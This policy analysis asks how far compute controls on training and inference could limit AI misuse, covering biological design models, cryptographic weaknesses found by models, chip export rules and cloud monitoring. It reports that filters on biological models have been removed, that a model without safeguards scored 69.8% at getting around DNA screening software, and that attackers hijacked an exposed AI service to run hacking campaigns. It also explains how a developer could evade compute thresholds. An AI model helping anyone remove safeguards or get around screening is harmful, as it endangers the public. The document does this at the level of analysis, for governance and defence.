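Most biological design models are much smaller than the largest language models. One of the largest with public weights is Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. It learned from about 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, according to Igiogbe (2026), in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*. The biggest version has 40 billion parameters and treats each base pair as one token, so the usual formula gives:

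- 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The table compares this with the legal thresholds and with ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. The costs are based on the chip price used above for fine-tuning.

| Model or threshold | FLOP | Approximate cost of the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked US threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | $300,000 |
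| ESM3, largest version | 1.1 × 10^24 | $3.5 million |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10^24 | $7 million |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | $30 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | $300 million |

Evo 2 used about a fifth of the compute that triggers the EU's threshold and a forty-fifth of the American threshold. The EU's rule also applies only to general-purpose models, and a specialised DNA model probably isn't one. President Biden's order, which set a lower threshold for biological models, would have covered both models in the table but not AlphaFold 2. Many useful design tools are similarly small. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein design program about ten times faster than its predecessor, as open-source software.

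People disagree about what these models can do. Researchers at the Arc Institute used Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, and some of these worked in the laboratory. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) doubts that the viruses were very new, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on thousands of related genomes. eukaryote compares this to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking it for a long poem about an albatross. However new the viruses were, the result depended on specialists who fine-tuned the model, chose the most promising designs and tested them.

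Evo's developers trained the model without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, so that it would be bad at working with them. This safeguard seems weak. Scale, an AI company that worked with universities and SecureBio, reports that dangerous knowledge may survive in a filtered model's internal layers and that common techniques can recover it. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an AI engineer with no background in biology got past such filtering in a weekend, with help from a coding agent. These results agree with the cheap restorations of filtered protein models described earlier.

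Recovering the knowledge a model would have had doesn't make the model reliable, though. NTI reports that biological models still generalise poorly, particularly when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. A skilled team would have to test the designs to find out which ones work.

Language models are making the design tools easier to use. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that experts with AI agents can try far more designs than before, and that the agents can help people remove safeguards from open design models. A limit on the compute used to train biological models would not address either problem, because the agents are general language models and the design models are already public.

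### Materials, skill and acquisition

Sceptics argue that information has always been easier to get than the other things an attacker needs: the starting material, a laboratory, practical skill and a way to release the weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried and failed to kill people with biological agents in the 1990s. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult intended.

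Hong's trial supports the sceptics in one respect, because most participants failed even with several of these obstacles removed. They had a fully equipped laboratory stocked with the right materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the term "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, is used for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which huge numbers of people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022.

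Hong's results support part of this. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. The trial also lasted just eight weeks, and an attacker could take longer. But the same novices rarely completed the whole sequence, and Jia's estimates cover skill, not the materials.

Both sides can be partly right because an attack requires every step to succeed, so the chances of success at each step multiply. If there are five steps and someone has an even chance at each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI raises the chance at two of those steps to 75%, the overall chance more than doubles, to about 7%. But if the chance of obtaining the material is only 1%, the overall chance cannot exceed 1%, however good the AI's advice is.

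Control of materials is therefore most useful when advice is freely available, and it works whatever model the attacker has. One such control is DNA synthesis screening. Laboratories usually order long pieces of DNA from specialised companies, many of which compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. AI may weaken the sequence check. SecureBio tests whether AI agents can get around the screening software, and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%. The score does not measure whether AI can get past the customer check. The public version refused the task, but someone with an equally capable open-weight model would not face that refusal, so suppliers may have to rely more on customer checks.

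Chemical weapons depend even more on materials than biological weapons do. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so causing more harm requires more of it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts the main ingredients. Far less public evidence exists on what AI adds than in biology. The assessment of Mythos Preview included tests by two experts in chemical defence, but no public trial in chemistry has been comparable with Hong's.

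### Which class each route falls in

| Route | Novice | Trained biologist | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on known weapons | Inference-only; modest uplift from 2025 models, unknown from 2026 ones | Inference-only; better plans, but no public laboratory trial | Inference-only, with little uplift where the state already has experts |
| Advice on novel weapons | Frontier training | Frontier training | Frontier training |
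| Design models | Little use without laboratory skill | Mostly fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, or a new model below the general thresholds |

For novices, the most likely change is that better models will make the first route more dangerous. The added danger could come from the next open-weight release or from models people have already downloaded, and we could find out which only through a new laboratory trial. If today's open models already give most of the help a novice can use, limiting future training would prevent little of this misuse.

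Trained biologists are a more immediate concern. They can recognise a wrong answer, ask better questions and carry out the work. In planning trials, AI helped them substantially. A design model would usually need fine-tuning for a harmful purpose, unless someone has already shared a suitable copy.

The second row is marked "frontier training" because Anthropic judges that even Mythos 5.2 cannot replace the expertise that a novel weapon requires. To replace it, an attacker would need a more capable model, which training controls could delay. This classification rests largely on one company's assessment of its own models. That assessment is also about whether a model can fully replace experts, and a model that can't may still save a well-resourced team a lot of time.

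A state can train its own design model for a few million dollars and run it on its own computers, where no supplier can refuse a request. It can also make its own materials. According to a policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly have to deter a state.

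## Misuse that needs a new frontier model

Today's accessible models, even with some fine-tuning, are still not enough to cause some harms. On current evidence, these include designing a novel biological weapon without rare experts and, probably, breaking some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

People who misuse a new frontier model will rarely have trained it. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $300 million in computing alone, so a criminal has to wait for a company to train the model, and controls on training can change how long that takes.

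States and insiders at the developer are the exceptions. A rich state can pay for its own training run, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* predicts that authoritarian states will get much closer to the frontier than individuals can. An employee of the developer can use a new model months before the public, perhaps without the safeguards added for customers. Once that model is capable enough, the employee needs only to run it to misuse it. Restricting and logging staff access would reduce this risk more than limiting training would.

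### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. They have also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to both commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks.

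The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations will probably have to replace the affected algorithms, which takes much longer than installing a software fix. The newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses.

This misuse is only provisionally classed as needing a new frontier model, because a model people can already use might be able to find the same weaknesses. Outsiders cannot test this without knowing which algorithms to examine. AI had also been getting better at codebreaking for months. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected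 systems in use.

By the estimates given earlier, an open-weight model appears roughly seven months to a year after an equally capable frontier model finishes training, so the ability may not stay in this class for long. If the unreleased models finished training in September 2026, which is only a guess, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between April and September 2027. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that the ability comes with general progress and that a third developer could soon have it. The announcement may also help rivals, who now know there is something to find. If the methods leaked, an attacker might not need an AI model at all.

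Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. An organisation that keeps to a slower schedule could still be using the old algorithms when an open-weight model can break them. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching will not protect old messages, which a spy agency may have recorded and could decrypt later.

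Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July, before the December announcement, that AI codebreaking could hardly have come at a better time because organisations were already replacing their old algorithms.

### What a training control can achieve

Training controls can delay a capability needed for this kind of misuse, but probably can't prevent it for good. This is an inference from Sastry and colleagues' account of how compute governance weakens as training gets cheaper and easier to spread over many places. In *Increased Compute Efficiency*, Pilz, Heim and Brown similarly conclude that overseeing the biggest developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". They expect a joint pause to work only while few developers have the capability.

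Sastry and colleagues describe two ways to slow the whole AI field. Governments could limit how many AI chips manufacturers make each year, which might let safety research catch up but would raise prices and discourage investment in factories. Or they could buy most of the leading chips and release them gradually, reviewing the pace perhaps every six months. Neither policy would remove existing chips or stop people from inventing better algorithms. A country that slowed down might achieve little if its rivals carried on.

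Better algorithms limit the delay. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and governments ban training runs above 10^24, the limit in one proposed international agreement. A developer could produce the ability within that limit after about four years at the slow rate, or little more than 13 months at the fast rate. Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

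A rule that slows the leading developers delays both attackers and defenders. If Anthropic and OpenAI had not trained their unreleased models, they might not have found the weaknesses, and they would have had less reason to hurry their own migration. A rule that slows only trailing developers gives defenders more time with the better model, but it fails if the leaders publish their weights or someone steals them.

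The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the two companies cite, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a strong objection to restricting researchers who look for weaknesses to fix them, but a weaker objection to denying chips to adversaries.

### When delay is worth having

Delay has a lasting benefit mainly if defences improve in the meantime. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that an attack ability would cause damage at a rate of H dollars a year against today's defences. Defensive work reduces this rate steadily, at a speed k. If defenders have worked for P years when the ability becomes accessible, and they carry on at the same speed, the total damage from then on is:

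- Total damage = (H ÷ k) × e^(−kP)

The table uses a made-up H of $10 billion a year.

| Defensive work before the ability spreads | Damage if defences halve the rate each year (k = 0.69) | Damage if they cut it by 10% each year (k = 0.105) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $14.4 billion | $94.9 billion |
| Six months | $10.2 billion | $90.0 billion |
| One year | $7.2 billion | $85.4 billion |
| Two years | $3.6 billion | $76.9 billion |

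With fast defensive progress, a one-year delay halves the total damage, from $14.4 billion to $7.2 billion. But if defenders do nothing until the attacks begin, P is still zero after the delay, and the same $14.4 billion of damage comes a year later. With slow progress, a one-year delay prevents more damage, $9.5 billion compared with $7.2 billion, because each year of exposure causes so much damage, but 90% of the total remains. In either case, the net benefit of a delay is the damage it prevents minus what people lose by waiting for a useful model.

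Computer security is probably closer to the fast column, at least for software that updates itself, while some biological threats may be closer to the slow column. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations such as hospitals and water treatment plants had only months to prepare for cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Many of these organisations replace their systems slowly, so a few extra months would help them less than they would help a browser maker.

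### Chips and the release lag

The US chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is an attempt to slow AI developers that trail the leaders. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in other countries without importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for exporting such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

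The best available clue to the possible delay concerns Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight models. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

We estimate that this would lengthen the average release lag by about three months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models when its weights came out. Suppose that each major release starts two months behind. If the next one follows six months later, the gap grows from two months to eight before it narrows again, and averages five. With a year between releases, it grows from two months to 14 and averages eight. In the example above, giving defenders the extra three months would reduce the total damage by 16% with fast defensive progress and by less than 3% with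 slow progress.

The real gain could be smaller if another developer releases a good open-weight model in between, or larger because a company with less computing power would probably be further behind at each release. The report about Moonshot is a forecast from a company that would benefit from looser rules. It assumes a complete loss of access, but the US government can still grant licences. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

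### Whether training compute is a good guide to danger

Rules that slow or supervise frontier developers usually identify them by training compute. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) questions whether this works, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. In a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Hooker calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker was then head of research at Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in how governments set these rules. Cohere's policy primer based on the essay, *The Limits of Thresholds*, recommends thresholds that change over time, other ways of choosing models for scrutiny, and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

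Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. They call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks. But they think Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds. In their view, a threshold should be a first filter, used to pick out the models that regulators should look at and whose risks companies must investigate. The results of those investigations should then determine which safeguards the company needs. Tests of dangerous abilities are better guides to risk, but they are harder to carry out than a FLOP count and mostly come after training.

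Abilities can also appear suddenly as models grow, which makes forecasts based on compute less useful. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in early versions of GPT-3. Models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but an attack that either works or fails could show the same kind of jump.

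Training-compute thresholds work well for catching the first model capable of this kind of misuse because, by definition, the ability first appears near the largest training runs of the day, which are far above the legal thresholds. They are poor at catching the models that follow. By Epoch AI's estimates, for example, Kimi K2.5 caught up with Grok 4 while staying below the European threshold. A threshold can therefore give governments early warning, but a ban set at the same level would only briefly keep others from catching up.

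Over time, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, or lower it because better algorithms make small training runs more dangerous. Heim and Koessler see reasons for both and suggest combining compute with other measures, such as test results or the number of users.

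One of their 2024 recommendations is now out of date. They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because later training used so little. Z.ai has since used further training alone to more than double its model's ability to develop exploits.

### Getting the ability with less training compute

Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute usually gets a weaker model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that weaken the link between compute and capability.

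| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further | About 2% better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14% of the original compute |
| Model reuse | Trains a new model with help from an older one, for example by distillation | Saves up to 90% of training compute |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Saves 20–76% |
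| Extra inference | Lets the model work much longer on each task | 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces about 99% of training compute |

The estimates are rough because most come from experiments designed for other purposes. The European and American thresholds already address part of the problem by including a developer's own fine-tuning, but model reuse is harder to cover. If reuse cut training compute by 90%, a developer could match the ability of a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold.

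Extra inference matters most for misuse that has to succeed only once. Suppose a frontier model could find a valuable software flaw for $1,000. If the estimate held for this task, a model with one hundredth of the training compute could find it for $100,000 to $1 million. That would be too expensive for most criminals but cheap for a spy agency. The trade-off has limits, and a weaker model may be unable to do some tasks however long it runs.

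### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also hide banned training by dividing it among many small sites. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data after every step. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps. The sites then send one another compressed summaries of their changes, average them and continue. This requires far less communication, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some computation.

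In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated how far this could go. Rahman assumed that each site had at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips and an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection, and that the developer had about two years. The last column gives the compute a well-designed run in one data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

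| Training compute | Small sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent run in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (American thresholds) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The hidden run that passes the American thresholds would produce a model only about as good as an efficient run could produce with a fifth of the compute. This is partly because each small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more data than is efficient. Even after this loss, the $31 million run would have slightly more effective compute than Epoch AI estimates was used for Kimi K2.5. A state with data and methods as good as those used for Kimi K2.5 might therefore get a strong model.

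The largest real training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 as much compute as the largest simulated run. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to thousands of copies, so the results for the most expensive simulated runs are the least certain. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data and can keep the project secret for up to two years.

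Current laws give developers little reason to hide a training run by spreading it over many sites. The thresholds still apply to a model trained this way, and a company is unlikely to spend billions of dollars hiding a run to avoid publishing a safety report. Rahman's results matter more for a future ban, which a determined state or company might try to evade.

Slower internet connections would make evasion much more expensive. At 10 megabits per second, the simulated cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP rises from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But governments could hardly impose such speeds on everyone, and the training sites could disguise their encrypted traffic. Rahman has more confidence in registering chips, rewarding whistleblowers and limiting both the memory and the computing power of unregistered clusters. Hidden training takes more chips than ordinary training, so a registry that covered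 most chips would make it hard to assemble enough of them unnoticed.

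## Whether compute limits could cover running a model

A register of chips could expose hidden training, but it would not stop anyone from running a model they already have. Governments could also limit or monitor the computing power people use to run models, which might hinder misuse that takes a great deal of computing, such as mass surveillance. These measures would do almost nothing about fraud, because a fraudster needs no more computing than many ordinary businesses.

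### Ordinary work takes as much computing

Puri also estimated how much computing five legitimate jobs take, and the table compares these with two of the harm campaigns Puri simulated. The campaign figures cover only writing the messages. They come from applying the usual inference formula to Puri's assumptions about the number and length of the messages and the model size.

| Job | FLOP |
|---|---|
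| Training a recommendation engine for advertising | 10^18 to 10^19 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| **Phishing campaign, 2,500 to 25,000 emails** | 10^15 to 7.5 × 10^17 |
| **Disinformation campaign, 50,000 to 100,000 posts** | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car, four hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Screening a day's email for 1,000 employees | 10^14 to 10^15 |
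| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |

Puri concludes that each legitimate job takes more computing than any of the campaigns. The figures don't support that for the call centre or the email screening, both of which take less than the smallest version of the disinformation campaign. The AlphaFold comparison supports the conclusion better, since one academic study takes about as much computing as the larger campaigns.

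That is enough to make a limit impractical. To stop the largest version of the disinformation campaign, a government would have to cut people off before they reached 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which a leading 2024 chip can do in about 25 minutes. The same limit would also prevent the training of the recommendation engine and probably block the protein study. Puri warns that export controls this strict would hurt chipmakers, strain international relations and hinder research. Rules that don't depend on computing power, like the EU's ban on nudification systems, avoid this problem.

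### Containing a dangerous model after training

A government might accept much more intrusive monitoring to prevent a catastrophe caused by a model than to stop phishing. Barnett considers what such monitoring would involve. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Someone who divided 100,000 chips into servers of eight could run copies of the model in 12,500 places.

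Governments would therefore have to monitor even small clusters of AI chips, and either detect prohibited work, such as weapons development, or check that the chips ran only approved models. If only a limited group had the weights, governments might stop them from spreading, but could hardly verify that no other copies existed. If the weights were public and the model could run on an unmonitored cluster, Barnett thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running it. Preventing a model from being trained would take far fewer resources than controlling its use afterwards.

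Barnett also suggests that governments could already limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to use cloud services instead. This would keep more of the chips in large data centres that governments can find. It would not affect the gaming cards and home computers that already run smaller models.

### When an attack needs a lot of inference

Monitoring would be easier if, as Ord describes, each use of a model took so much computing that having its weights was not enough. If each task took 100 times more inference, the same chips could do only a hundredth as many tasks. Barnett adds that the work might be possible only on large clusters, which governments might already be monitoring.

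But Ord does not expect heavy users to be easy to find. Inference is much easier to spread over several locations than training is, so relying on it more would reduce the need for the giant data centres that governments can track. It would also undermine training thresholds. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times more inference improves a model about as much as five times more training compute. A model trained on 10^24 FLOP could therefore use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained on about 6 × 10^26, well above the American thresholds. Current techniques often stop helping long before that point, though developers are improving them quickly.

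Adding inference to the thresholds, which apply to a model based on its training compute, would make them depend on how each person uses the model.

The best public evidence from hacking suggests that some serious attacks need too little inference to stand out. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to produce Firefox exploits at a computing cost of about $1,000 each, roughly the price of a day on an eight-chip server.

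A limit on inference could still reduce harm that grows with the amount of computing used. Puri gives mass surveillance and automated drone swarms as examples, and contrasts them with designing a deadly pathogen, which might take very little computing. The table extends this to other kinds of misuse. Its estimates assume leading 2024 chips running as efficiently as in training. They also assume a 405-billion-parameter model for hacking and a 30-billion-parameter model for the other tasks.

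| Misuse | Does more computing mean more harm? | Illustrative amount of computing | What a limit could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Yes, it covers more people | 1,700 chips to read 10,000 tokens a day about each of 100 million people | Reduce how many people the system covers |
| Hacking many networks | Yes, while vulnerable targets remain | 80 chips for a month to attack 1,000 small networks | Slow the attacks |
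| Mass phishing or propaganda | Only a little, since sending messages and finding an audience are harder | One chip for a day to write a million emails | Very little |
| A single fraud | No | Seconds or minutes on one chip | Nothing |
| A single pathogen design | No | Possibly very little | Nothing; controls on materials, such as DNA synthesis screening, matter more |

Governments carry out most mass surveillance, and they are unlikely to enforce a compute limit against themselves. Other countries can restrict the chips these governments buy, which is one reason export controls matter for running models as well as training them. Cost is already an obstacle for criminals who hack many networks. At $4 per chip-hour, attacking 1,000 networks would cost about $220,000, unless the criminals used someone else's computers.

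### What cloud companies can see

To run a large model, anyone who can't afford a suitable server has to rent computing power, so cloud companies are well placed to notice misuse. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep records for regulators, verify what large customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. Banks do similar work under money-laundering laws. President Biden's order, since revoked, took a first step by telling American providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models.

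Providers already have billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish training from inference and measure the compute used, without reading the customer's data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. It is also less accurate when a customer splits a training run among several providers, and splitting work this way can help people get around identity checks.

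A provider cannot tell whether a customer is misusing a model just from knowing that they are running it. Fraud and customer service both involve inference, and Puri points out that a phone scam script can sound much like ordinary telemarketing. The provider would have to look at the content to tell them apart.

Goemans and colleagues suggest automated checks that keep logs only when they detect particular kinds of misuse, such as work on pathogens. These checks are easier when the cloud company serves the model itself. Customers who rent hardware and run their own model may need confidential computing, which prevents the provider from reading data while it is being processed. Checking content without breaking that protection would require further technical advances. Unusually heavy use might reveal someone searching software for flaws, but only if few legitimate customers use as much.

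False alarms would be a serious problem because misuse is rare. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is a criminal and a check wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 100 innocent customers for every criminal. Goemans and colleagues therefore favour combining signals. A warning about content together with a jump in computing use might justify inspecting some logs, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for the work. They caution that privacy law and commercial contracts may rule out much of this, and that nobody has studied its feasibility in depth.

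### Which misusers these controls can stop

In a survey published in September 2026, Ansari rated how well each of twenty controls on inference would work against people with different roles and resources. The table shows how many controls Ansari rated adequate.

| Misuser | Few resources | Moderate resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of someone else's service | 13 | 6 | 3 |
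| Operator who hosts the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The controls work best against ordinary users because companies designed most of them for that purpose. A state with its own servers can switch off filters and falsify records. Ansari rated seventeen controls inadequate against such a state and three partly effective: rate limits, signed records of a model's actions, and hardware that can prove what software it is running.

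Someone who has used fine-tuning to remove a model's own safeguards may, with enough skill, also defeat outside restrictions that depend on the model's behaviour. But if the altered model runs on another company's platform, that company can still screen its output with a separate program, limit its use or close the account.

These ratings are partly a matter of judgement. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second person who checked the readiness ratings for seven of the controls agreed exactly on five. Ansari finds no shared way to monitor the use of open-weight models on private computers.

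Compute limits therefore largely can't cover home computers, and a customer turned away by an American cloud company may find a host abroad. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country could push AI work to places with weaker oversight. Some networks also split a single request among computers in different countries, so each operator handles only part of it.

Criminals can also hijack other people's models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, an attacker's software found the decoy and sent it instructions to plan and carry out a hacking campaign, allowing up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so the case does not show how well the attacks would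 have worked.

Hijacking makes the victim pay for the computing and hides the attacker. If the hijacked model runs on a rented server, the cloud company's identity check would identify the victim, who may be a legitimate customer. Monitoring could still help if the company noticed the sudden increase in use and warned the victim.

### Restricting hosts and commercial users

Governments could also make dangerous open-weight models harder to download or rent. MacCarthy opposes banning all open models but argues for banning those that fail a safety review (*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). American law can apply to download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

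MacCarthy quotes the technology reporter Tony Peng, who objects that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the weights. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break the law, and that a ban would make dangerous models less attractive and harder to find. On this view, the main gap is foreign companies and data centres, which the United States could address only by cooperating with other countries, especially China.

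Experience with image models supports Peng's point about downloads. When Civitai banned models that imitated real people, thousands of them reappeared on Hugging Face. A ban on hosting could achieve more, at least for the largest models. Few criminals can afford a server large enough to run Kimi K3, so without American hosts they would have to find a host abroad or settle for a smaller model. Cloud companies could easily stop offering a banned model as a service, but it would be harder to stop a customer from renting a bare server and loading the same weights under another name. The benefit of a hosting ban would also shrink as smaller models improved.

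*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had not imposed a blanket ban on these models by October 2026 and was relying on narrower measures, including bans on government purchases. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use the models. Its twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the AI components in a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

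Such a list would help because companies can rename and adapt a model, then build it into other products. Spending figures are a poor guide to how widely companies use Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid the models' developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

The main objection is cost. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) cites Chinese industry experts who warned that political pressure on companies like DoorDash would raise costs for American businesses and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the House Homeland Security Committee also acknowledges that the United States has no open-weight alternative comparable in price and performance.

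These restrictions would do little about deliberate misuse, because their main purpose is to reduce American dependence on Chinese technology. They might eventually reduce the developers' income, since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But criminals do not follow rules for federal contractors. The House report describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. An American ban on commercial use would not have prevented the attacker from using either.

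## What share of expected harm training controls miss

Controls on running a model would not affect most ordinary misuse, so it matters a lot how much harm governments could prevent by controlling training. Training controls miss nearly all incidents of misuse. They might miss almost none or almost all of the expected deaths, because rare catastrophes account for most of those deaths and nobody knows whether today's models are already good enough to help cause them.

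### A formula for the share

For each kind of misuse, let p be the probability that the harmful event happens in a given year and s its severity. For frequent crimes such as fraud, p is the expected number of cases. Let m be the fraction of this harm that training controls would not prevent. The share of expected harm that the controls miss is then:

- Share missed = sum of (p × s × m) ÷ sum of (p × s)

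The severity can be in dollars or deaths, or simply 1 for every incident.

For harm done with models people can already use, m is 1, because a limit on training cannot undo a finished training run. For harm that needs a future model, m is 1 − r, where r is the control's upstream reach written as a fraction. If F is the fraction of all expected harm that needs future models, the formula becomes:

- Share missed = 1 − r × F

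If 40% of expected harm requires future models and training-compute controls prevent half of that, the controls miss 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%, of expected harm. They miss little only if they prevent most of the harm that requires future models and that harm makes up most of the total.

There seems to be no published estimate of this share. The closest work is probably the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of risk forecasts made by four leading AI models. The accompanying white paper includes preliminary forecasts of the risks under different policies. Methods for this kind of estimate are still unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list the questions the field still has to answer.

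### Harm that AI causes

The formula should count only the harm that AI adds, not all the harm in which someone used it. The OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, shows how records can mix the two. The monitor classifies a news story about scammers impersonating tax officials as an AI incident because the scammers used generative AI and their victims lost money and personal information. But criminals impersonated tax officials long before generative AI existed, and would have cheated some of these people without it.

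In a phishing experiment at a German university, AI personalization raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%. If losses rose in proportion, AI would be responsible for about 43% of the money lost to the personalized emails. The same share of the $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI counted for 2025 would be about $390 million. This is only a rough illustration of how much of that total AI may have caused, since clicks are a poor proxy for losses and the FBI's figure covers many kinds of fraud.

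### Counting incidents

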